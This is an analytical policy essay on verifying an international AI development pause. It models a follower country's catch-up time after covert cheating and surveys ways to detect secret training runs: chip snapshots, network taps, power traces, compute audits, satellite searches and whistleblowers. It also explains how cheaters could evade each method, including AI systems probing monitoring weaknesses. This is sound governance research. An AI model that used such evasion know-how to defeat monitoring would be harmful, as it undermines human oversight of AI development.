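All four views depend on how long a cheater needs to reach breakout. In Gan's main example, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to reach it at the start of a pause. Two years later it would need less than six months, even though neither country's AI has improved. Monitoring that was fast enough when the parties signed can therefore become too slow before anyone has cheated.

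### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

B, the follower, makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a each month. It also learns from A's models and methods, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. Gan calls this second source diffusion. If A halts and B carries on, B's own research closes the same amount every month, but diffusion closes less and less, because B has less left to learn. If the gap is G when A halts, then after t months it is

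(G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

The *raw lead* is the number of months B is behind. If B was keeping pace before the halt, the raw lead is G/(a + δG), the gap divided by B's speed at that moment.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and B moves at 16.7 units a month, so the raw lead is six months. If 3.4 of those units come from B's own research and 13.3 from diffusion, then δ is 0.133 and the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months. B closes 69 units in the first six months and needs another six months to close the last 31.

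The figures of six and 12 months are judgements from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the US lead over China at about 4–8 months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan chose a and δ to fit these figures in a fuller version of the model, where B's research also speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. In that version, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially supplies 81 per cent of B's progress. Nobody measured that 81 per cent, which is the share required for the model to turn a six-month lead into a 12-month catch-up time.

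### Why the time falls while both sides comply

During the pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Their compute doubles every six months, which Gan notes is about how fast training compute has grown since the early 2010s. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. If B starts cheating after a year of compliance, its own research begins at twice the speed it would have had on the first day, and after two years at four times that speed. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time shrinks by a smaller factor.

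The table shows the result, with the lowest monitoring rate that would deter B and what each country gets from the pause after paying for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Compute, relative to the start | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
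| 18 | 8 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so at month 18 the pause is barely worth keeping and at month 24 both would rather race. In this example, the countries can sustain cooperation only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window, meaning the shortest catch-up time at which monitoring is still worth its cost.

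A treaty with a fixed detection standard would fail sooner. Suppose it requires inspectors to detect any secret run within 10 months of its start. If B starts on the first day of the pause, A has two months to respond before B passes it. If B starts at month 12, it passes A after 8.61 months, about six weeks before the detection deadline. To keep two months for the response, inspectors would need to detect a run within 10 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 6.6 months if it starts a year in, and 3.7 months if it starts two years in.

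Gan's pause lasts 36 months, so from month 31.8 onwards A is due to restart before B could catch up. The dangerous period is therefore roughly months 19 to 32. By the same figures, a pause of about 25 months would have no such period, because by month 19 A's restart would be only about six months away. B could still gain by cheating, since it would be closer to A at the restart than before. Plan A's pause is longer, at five years.

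Cheaper monitoring could also close the dangerous period. With Gan's payoffs, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 17 per cent by month 24 and about 40 per cent by month 32. It is hard to say whether that is realistic, because the starting cost is an invented number.

The argument also assumes that B's secret programme gets its share of the new chips. If inspectors track every new chip, B's own research doesn't speed up while it waits, and the window shrinks slowly or not at all. But B could still seize declared chips and train on them openly, with a much larger stock than it had at the start.

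### How far the dates move

Month 18.9 depends on chosen inputs, and Gan reports how it changes with most of them.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
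| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower is six months behind but has the leader's compute | Never |
| Equal rivals, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, so cooperation lasts until the end date becomes the limiting factor. Doubling the cost lengthens the window to 13.8 months, which is more time than B needs even on the first day.

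A follower with as much compute as A is much harder to deter. In this version, B learns nothing from A and relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. B catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement can start at the baseline cost, though one could at half that cost.

If the two countries are level when they pause, a cheater passes its rival on the first day, so passing the rival can't be what counts as breakout. Gan instead supposes that a cheater wins once it has gained as much ground as a full-speed programme would have gained in the first Δ months after the pause began. With research speed doubling every year, a run that starts d months into the pause needs

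12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1)/2^(d/12)]

months to do this. For Δ = 12 the window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. A needs watching too. Gan's main example holds A's own window at 12 months throughout, but if A's secret runs also get faster in this way, the date for the original unequal pair moves from 18.9 to 12.4 as well.

Requiring B to do as much safety research as A, the leader, moves the date the other way. Inspectors would verify this term along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, matching A's research cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. The same cut lowers the game's 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

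The dates are most sensitive to replacing the game's risk figures with those from Gan's own simulation. The game assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under a pause and 40 per cent in a race, while the simulation gives 2.3 and 80 per cent. With the simulated figures, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, since before month 6.1 A would find a race too dangerous to restart. In a milder simulation, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once. Month 18.9 therefore seems more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast.

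### How far behind China is

Most measurements of the raw lead are slightly above Gan's six months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results put it level with US models only about two months old. CAISI's figure is probably better, because the agency committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to train for. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK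 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, was significantly below the latest frontier models on preliminary tests of hacking ability.

Other reports describe a smaller gap. According to the State of AI Report, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap has effectively closed. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had gained on American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected. But a model can lag by several months and still score almost as well on some tests. On one mathematics test in CAISI's set, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and the best US model 100, but on an unpublished software test the scores were 44 and 78.

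Most of these comparisons use release dates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the US lead because American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. A government running a secret programme would presumably hold back its best model too, so we can't tell from published lags how close such a programme is to the leading models.

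### How much of China's speed comes from following

The catch-up time depends as much on diffusion as on the raw lead. The next table uses the simple formula, with a and δ constant.

| Raw lead | Half of follower's progress from diffusion | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 months | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 4 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| 7 months | 9.7 months | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| 9 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 | 23.0 |

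At Epoch's average of seven months, B could need about 10 to 18 months, depending on a share that nobody has measured directly.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13–14 months behind American ones, instead of 6–7, if they could not follow them. This relies partly on an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top US companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on past gains from compute, IFP thinks this should produce a 13-month lead, and that Chinese companies win back about half of it through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk thinks they gain somewhat more than that from following, because they can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, hear about methods that work and sometimes steal secrets. These estimates don't measure how long catching up would take, but they support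 Gan's assumption that China would slow down as it drew level with a leader that had halted.

Some evidence points the other way. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese AI companies focus their research on efficiency much more than American ones do, largely because the Chinese companies lack chips. This could make their own research stronger than their compute suggests. ChinaTalk doubts it, since companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. Epoch AI also doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. It adds that a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for a new training run.

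The compute gap gives a rough check on Gan's calibration. Under the model's square-root rule, a follower with a sixteenth of A's compute should do research at a quarter of A's pace. Gan's follower works at only 13 per cent of A's pace, which corresponds to 1.7 per cent of A's compute. At about a quarter of A's pace, B would catch up in a little over nine months, and cooperation would end around month 8 or 9 instead of month 18.9. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of compute capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent. Those national totals imply an even shorter catch-up time of just under eight months.

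Going by the compute figures, the catch-up time could easily be nearer nine months than 12, but 12 could still be right. The square-root rule is an assumption, and if research speed were proportional to compute, a sixteenth of the compute would give only 6 per cent of the pace. A cheater also has to keep its run secret, so it could use only part of the country's compute.

Diffusion may be slowing. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting B's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Publishing all AI research, as Plan A would, presumably speeds up diffusion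 and shortens the catch-up time.

CNAS (2026) warns that copying could matter more once AI does much of the research. A country that copied a model good enough to do research could use it to speed up its own work, even if it never copied anything else. Gan's model includes part of this effect, because B's own research speeds up as its AI improves.

### Whether passing the frozen level is decisive

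In Gan's calibration, A stops at AI that fully automates software engineering, and the race ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. B can pass the first level and still lose the race to the second. Even if A waits the full 36 months, it finishes first, at month 39.6. By then compute has grown so much that A completes in 3.6 months what would have taken it 18 months at the start.

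Under the model's equations, B passes the frozen level at month 12 and stays ahead until about month 38, but it covers only about a fifth of the distance to the finishing line by the time A restarts. If finishing first is all that matters, A would win without detecting this run. The 12-month deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, as Gan assumes.

A's win depends on B's research being weak. If B works at a quarter of A's pace, as the 16-fold compute gap would imply, the same equations show B finishing before A, at about month 38. To finish first, A would have to restart by about month 34. That deadline is much later than the roughly nine months B needs to pass the frozen level, so the deadline depends more on how breakout is defined than on any of the measured inputs. The two deadlines converge as the rivals become more alike, and both are 4.4 months if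 B has as much compute as A.

This also explains most of the difference between Gan's 12 months and AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert Chinese project would need more than a decade. The longer estimate is the time needed to reach a decisive advantage, which is much further away than the level at which A stopped. The covert project also has a small stock of chips that hardly grows.

People disagree about how much a country could do with a temporary lead. GovAI researcher Zilan Qian quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as writing that the US can slow down only by as much as its lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the demand for a larger lead comes more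 from fear of losing a race than from the evidence.

Even a short lead can matter, partly because progress speeds up near the end. At full speed in Gan's model, the second half of the distance to the finishing line takes only 3 of the 18 months. A six-month lag is about 6 per cent of the whole distance at the start, but about 70 per cent when the leader finishes. A lead that means little today could therefore become a very large gap in what the two countries' systems can do.

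A leader might also use its advantage before others catch up. Axios reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. A country that had such a system a year before its rival might do lasting damage with it, although the rival would have had time to strengthen its defences during the pause.

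Since 2023, Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind American ones on Epoch's measure, which suggests that leads don't last. A cheater's lead might last longer, though, because rivals couldn't study a secret system or train on its outputs, as Chinese companies could with the American models.

Secrecy would also limit what the cheater gains. JPMorganChase contrasts an American bet that the best models bring a lasting strategic advantage with a Chinese strategy of using AI widely across the economy and exporting it. If wide use matters more, a secret system is worth much less, because a country can't put it to work in thousands of companies without revealing it. Its main value would be for a few uses that can stay secret, such as intelligence, cyberattacks and further AI research. AI research probably matters most, since only it could make a temporary lead permanent.

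### What governments would have to measure

IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development. To set a detection deadline, they would need at least the following:

- The raw lead, including models that companies or governments have not released. Tests that developers have not seen would give the most reliable comparison.
- How much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The new barriers to distillation offer a natural experiment. If they work and the Chinese lag grows over the next year, the size of the change would help to estimate δ. If the lag stays the same, China's own research is probably stronger than Gan assumes.
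- How much faster research goes with more compute. Companies could estimate this from their own records, but they have little reason to publish the answer.
- How fast compute grows during a pause, and how much of the new stock a cheater could use in secret. An agreement that tracks new chips would produce much of this information itself.
- What a country could do with a system slightly better than its rival's, and how long it would need to do it. War games and tests of specific military or cyber tasks could narrow the range. This is the hardest item to measure, and in the example above it makes the difference between a deadline of nine months and one of almost three years.

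## How soon a secret training run would be found

Nobody knows how long finding a secret training run would take, because no agreement has given inspectors the access they would need. The evidence consists of proposed verification designs, laboratory tests and a few studies of which data centres outsiders can spot. It suggests that inspectors could detect misuse of declared chips within weeks or months if the designs work, but that a small hidden site could stay secret for years. In Gan's main example, detection and response together must take less than 12 months at the start of a pause, and less than six months two years later.

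Inspectors know where declared chips are, but they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work that uses the same hardware. Any large computation at a hidden site would be suspicious, but inspectors have to find the site first.

### Sampling declared chips

Shavit (2023) proposed a four-step verification design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Much of the later work builds on this design.

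1. At random moments, the software built into each AI chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and stores it where the owner can't alter it.
2. The owner keeps the copy, called a snapshot, and a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
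4. The owner has to produce a transcript that explains each snapshot, and inspectors check that this training would really have led to it. A refusal counts as a sign of guilt.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in a permitted model just before each one. The design also assumes that an owner can't invent a false training history that ends in exactly the same numbers, an assumption Shavit considers plausible but doesn't prove.

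Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a share f of the chips took part in a run, Stigler's formula for secret price cuts also gives the chance that a random sample of s chips includes at least one of them:

1 − (1 − f)^s.

If the run used 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 230 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it used only 0.1 per cent, the sample has to be about 2,300 for the same chance. The total number of chips hardly matters if the share stays the same, but a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so finding it takes a larger sample.

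Shavit's fuller formula calculates the share of chips a run uses from the run's size and length, and allows for chips that have not saved a snapshot recently. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of them save at least one in 30 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 314 H100s at full speed. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it in a stock of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 770 a year, or 64 a month. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so one would be enough.

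Monitoring the whole world would take more people. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch a run of this size among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. There are now about 20 million frontier AI chips. If they were all three times as fast as an H100, meeting the same standard would take roughly 460 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

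These figures are for detecting a run within 30 days of its *end*. A year-long run could therefore be found as late as 13 months after it began, a month after breakout in Gan's example. Inspectors would usually find it earlier, because they would be sampling throughout the year. If an unexplained snapshot counts as evidence from the first day, checking 64 chips a month gives a monitoring rate of about 0.19 a month and a mean detection delay of just over five months. That rate is about six times the minimum for deterrence in Gan's example.

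In Shavit's calculation, a snapshot counts as evidence only after the run has passed the legal limit, so the design reliably catches only runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors who want to catch a run before it reaches the limit must treat it as suspicious at some fraction of the limit, which requires taking more samples and examining more innocent runs.

A cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors get more chances to sample each one. A cheater who uses more chips to finish sooner is harder to catch in time. With twelve times as many chips, the run would take a month, and the usual 64 checks would probably catch it, but perhaps only as it finished. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it after a week, when only half the chips would have saved a snapshot, inspectors would need to check about 120 chips that week. Doing this every week for a stock of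 100,000 chips would take about six inspectors, which still seems cheap.

Chips could also send their hashes to a central server. A run on 1,000 chips would produce a hash about every 14 minutes, so a violation could be detected within a day. But a government that owns the chips can take them apart, and Shavit expects it could defeat their security, so inspectors would still have to examine some chips for damage.

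Several parts of the design were unfinished when Shavit published it. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. No simple method could distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have had to keep some chips outside the system. Exempting 1 per cent of a stock of 100,000 chips would leave 1,000 unwatched, three times as many as the year-long run needs.

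### Combining several kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers cover large projects, which use thousands of chips for several months.

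Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. If the layers work independently, their combined monitoring rate is the sum of their individual rates. Six layers with a mean detection delay of almost 16 years each would together reach the minimum deterrent rate in Gan's example. If each had a mean delay of 31 months, they would together find 90 per cent of secret runs within a year.

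The layers probably aren't fully independent, though. A government that controls a data centre also employs its staff, so it could tamper with sensors and intimidate potential whistleblowers at the same time.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly found that most methods needed years of research and development. But they thought governments could start physical inspections immediately, and that physical access could often make up for missing technology.

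### Checking what the chips computed

One way to check a declared job is to run part of it again. A network tap records the data going into and out of a group of chips, and the owner declares which program produced the output. Another computer then repeats a random sample of the work. If the results differ from the recorded output, the chips may have been doing undeclared work.

Repeating a small sample of computations can be enough to detect a secret training run. If checkers repeat one computation in 1,000 and a cheater has to falsify the records of 10,000, the chance that none of the false records is checked is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The detection delay then depends mainly on how soon the checkers repeat the sampled computations and how long the two sides take to rule out an equipment fault.

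Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard for rival governments to build a data centre that both trust to do this. To avoid this problem, Cankaya (2026) proposes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that each side supply computers it trusts and that the results be compared. The system is meant to be quick to install in existing data centres, but so far it is only a proposal in a working paper.

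Where network taps are placed affects how early they can reveal a secret run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device would make it harder to take a finished model out, but it wouldn't directly prevent a secret run inside. If inspectors noticed the run only when the model was taken out, the detection delay would be as long as the run itself. Taps on the network between the chips could reveal the run while it was still under way.

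Limits on network traffic could slow a run instead of exposing it. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be fast enough for text to and from users but not for the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. At 10 megabytes a second, an update of a trillion numbers at one byte each would take about 28 hours to send. A run with 10,000 such updates would spend more than 30 years sending data.

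Training methods that share updates less often would shorten this a lot, and they are improving. But traffic limits would be fairly easy to introduce, because they probably need only small changes to existing technology and don't require inspectors to see any code. Inspectors would then mainly need to notice if someone removed the limits, and cameras could help them do that.

Power use is another clue. Training repeats the same steps, about once a second in an example in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which can leave a regular rhythm in the electricity supply. In that paper's model, a data centre used only to answer users' questions doesn't show the same rhythm. But the site's electrical equipment can filter out the rhythm before a meter registers it.

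Training may be harder to disguise from measurements taken closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second electrical traces from chips running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. They also disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a version of the classifier fitted to examples of the others. For three of the four disguises, it caught training at least 99 per cent of the time.

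Detecting a secret training run would take longer than the five-second measurement, because inspectors would have to rule out false alarms. If a site took one trace a day from each of 10,000 chips, and 3 per cent of traces from permitted programs looked like training, inspectors would get 300 false alarms a day. Requiring three suspicious traces in a row would cut this to about one every four days if the errors were independent, but a permitted program that resembles training might trigger an alarm every time. Someone would still have to investigate before the other government accepted the finding.

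Companies that rent out cloud computing power could also look for customers who split a large job to stay below a legal limit. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the companies could probably detect such splitting.

### Regular reports on compute use

A company could also publish regular accounts of how it uses its chips and have an outside auditor check them. Lifland (2026) proposes this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* as a first step towards slowing AI development. The auditor would also have to look for hidden compute.

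*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company might log every computing job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. The company would then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers and research that makes AI more capable, and publish the totals. To hide a secret training run, the company would have to leave it out of the log or label it falsely.

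Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks as an example. A run that began on the first day of a reporting period would then go unreported for two weeks, and one that began on a random day would go unreported for a week on average. If the auditor needed another month, the longest delay would be about six weeks.

That assumes the auditor notices the run. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to manipulate it. They estimate that a proposed system with additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under that pressure. If a company with a million H100s could hide 6 per cent of its computing, it would have the equivalent of 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Reporting every week instead of every two weeks wouldn't help if the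 same gap appeared in every report.

Random checks could fill part of the gap. If 6 per cent of the chips were doing forbidden work and inspectors could recognise it, checking 38 chips would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company claims don't make AI more capable, with larger projects more likely to appear. A mislabelled project that used 5 per cent of the compute in this category would have a 79 per cent chance of appearing in any one report, though readers would still have to recognise from the description that it was mislabelled.

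The table shows how far along each method is and what delay it might cause. No standard checking interval exists, apart from the intervals that Shavit and Dean and Larsen give.

| Method | Readiness | Checking interval | Delay it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling chips for snapshots | Needs suitable chips and a secure way to check transcripts | 30 days in Shavit's example | Up to 30 days after the run ends in most cases; less with more samples |
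| Reports on compute use | Companies could begin with their own records; strong auditing is a proposal | Two weeks in Dean and Larsen's example | Up to two weeks plus the audit, if the run is too large to hide in the error |
| Repeating declared work | Proposed design | None set | Depends on how soon checkers repeat a sample and resolve mismatches |
| Traffic limits | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology | Continuous | Time taken to notice that someone has removed the limits |
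| Electrical measurements | Laboratory test | Five-second traces | Seconds for a warning; unknown for an accepted finding |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible with little preparation | None set | Unknown |

All these methods will also have to withstand attacks by cheaters using AI. Forethought worries that a cheater could use millions of AIs with the abilities of human experts to look for weaknesses in a monitoring system, and proposes that AI systems worldwide should refuse to do this. A method that survived attacks by human testers might therefore fail later in a pause, when the response window would also be shrinking.

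### Finding a hidden site

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The next table shows what outsiders could see at each size and how long a run of 10^26 FLOP would take, as calculated earlier.

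| H100-equivalents | What outsiders could see | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power and cooling system, difficult to conceal | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 289 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 7.9 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

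A single site too small to recognise in satellite images would therefore take most of a year or longer to finish the run, unless algorithms improved.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every site above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, as *How to Catch a GPU* notes. But the program only had to classify sites, not search a country for them, so the study did not measure how long a search would take.

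Nobody was trying to hide those sites, either. If a government actively conceals a site, *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers the larger size difficult to hide. This range matters most for deterrence because the run would take between one and nine and a half months. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers underwater data centers an unlikely but possible way to cheat.

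The number of candidate sites gives a rough idea of how long a search might take. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a hidden site passed for an ordinary data centre and inspectors visited 20 a week in random order, they would find it after about 33 weeks on average with 1,325 candidates, and after about 14 years with 30,000. A search in one country would be shorter, and good intelligence could shorten it much further. But a site that looked like a warehouse or a factory wouldn't be among the candidates.

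Electricity records could help, but the inspected country's power companies would have to provide them. A 10-megawatt site is a large customer. A 0.1-megawatt site would be harder to pick out because it uses no more electricity than a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Satellite monitoring doesn't require the inspected country's permission, so it is probably more useful against an uncooperative government.

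A large site also takes time to build, so satellites might spot it before training starts and the detection delay begins. A cheater could avoid this risk by using an existing building or by finishing construction before the agreement took effect.

People who know about a secret training run might report it even if satellites can't see it. If n people know and each has a small chance q of reporting it in a given year, the monitoring rate is about nq a year. With 200 people and a 1 per cent chance each, the rate is 2 a year and the mean detection delay is six months. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the mean delay is five years. To reach the minimum deterrent rate in Gan's example, each of the 200 people would need a chance of just under 0.2 per cent.

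How soon a secret training run would be found depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are, as Baker and colleagues point out. A government can choose people it trusts, keep most of them from knowing what their work is for, and threaten their families. But one technician who leaves the country with documents could provide much better evidence than a satellite image.

### How long past programmes stayed secret

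Secret weapons programmes give some idea of how long governments can hide large projects. The start dates in the table are approximate, and exposure means when outsiders obtained or announced strong evidence.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | Delay | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Inspections after the Gulf War |
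| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2001 | August 2002 | 1–2 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2–3 years | Western intelligence |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Israeli intelligence |
| Soviet biological weapons programme, in breach of the treaty | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A defector |

Every delay is longer than the 12 months in Gan's example. But enrichment plants and reactors also take years to build, so these delays were not necessarily too long. Outsiders exposed Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor before any of them began operating. In Iraq, the war interrupted the programme before it produced a bomb. Only the Soviet programme had clearly reached its goal, since it had produced biological weapons on a large scale long before the defector left. An AI project might need only months to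 reach breakout, so a two-year delay would be far more dangerous.

The delay also depends on what counts as the start and what counts as exposure. The public heard of Natanz about a year after construction began there, but about 17 years after Iran started working on enrichment in the 1980s. Western governments knew about Fordow for some time before they announced it, so the public date overstates how long their search took. The public date may still be the right one for a treaty if other countries need to see the evidence before they will act.

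Iraq's case also shows that inspectors can check declared material and still miss secret work. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and checked the declared material there, while secret work went on in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors could likewise receive an accurate account of declared AI chips and miss a training run on undeclared ones.

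The Soviet case shows that relying on whistleblowers is risky, because even a large workforce doesn't guarantee early exposure. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, although many knew only part of it. If there were 30,000 and it took 14 years for one to give the West a detailed account, each had roughly a one in 400,000 chance of doing so in any year. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 employees would stay secret for about 2,000 years. However, one case can't establish a rate, and an AI engineer may find it much easier to contact foreigners than a Soviet scientist did.

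The biggest problem with the table is that it includes only programmes that outsiders found. The average delay for the five is about 6.6 years, using the midpoint of each range. Suppose that programmes are found at a constant rate, that the true mean delay is 20 years and that all the programmes began 15 years ago. About 47 per cent would still be secret, and the average delay for those already found would be about 6.6 years, as in the table, though the true mean is three times as long.

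So we can't use the average to estimate how long a typical programme stays secret. The missing cases could also include governments that never started a programme because they expected to be caught, in which case detection worked better than it appears from the table. Five cases are too few to separate these possibilities.

### How to measure the delay for AI

No equivalent record exists for AI, because nobody has yet tested whether inspectors working under an agreement can find a secret training run. Laboratory tests measure whether a sensor can detect training, and satellite studies measure whether an image shows a data centre, but neither measures how long it would take in total to find a secret run.

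Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which a friendly team tries to defeat the system. A pilot could directly measure the delay on declared chips. A referee would pick a secret start date, and engineers at a cooperating company would begin a harmless training run without declaring it. Inspectors would not know whether a run was under way. The referee would record when they raised an alarm and when a separate panel, playing the other government, accepted the evidence. Some periods should contain no secret run, so that the referee can also count false alarms.

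With 20 such runs, governments could test whether monitoring exceeds the minimum in Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of finding a run within the response window. If the true chance were only 32 per cent, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that inspectors would find 12 or more of the 20 in time, so 12 successes would be good evidence that monitoring was strong enough for that example. Showing that monitoring could stop almost every run would be harder. Even if inspectors found all 20 in time, the true chance could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent.

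These results would apply only to the cheating methods the engineers tried. A company's engineers may be less skilled than a government's, so the trial should give them plenty of time to prepare and full knowledge of the monitoring system.

To estimate how long hidden sites would take to find, a government could time analysts as they search a region that contains data centres missing from public records. A cheaper test would use old satellite images of sites that are now public. Analysts who didn't know the answers would go through the images in date order, and the date of the first image in which they flagged a site would show how long detection took. Most of those sites were never deliberately hidden, so the result would be a lower limit on the delay for a concealed one.

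Whistleblowing is much harder to test. Employees who know a run is an exercise have no reason to risk their careers by reporting it, and making them believe it was real would be unethical.

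## Whether punishment would follow detection in time

A secret training run that inspectors find in month 4 can still reach breakout in month 12 if nobody acts on the finding. Iklé (1961), a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in *After Detection—What?*, when governments were debating a ban on nuclear tests. He argued that a government planning to cheat fears the response more than detection, so even near-certain detection won't deter it if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

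### What a cheater has to fear

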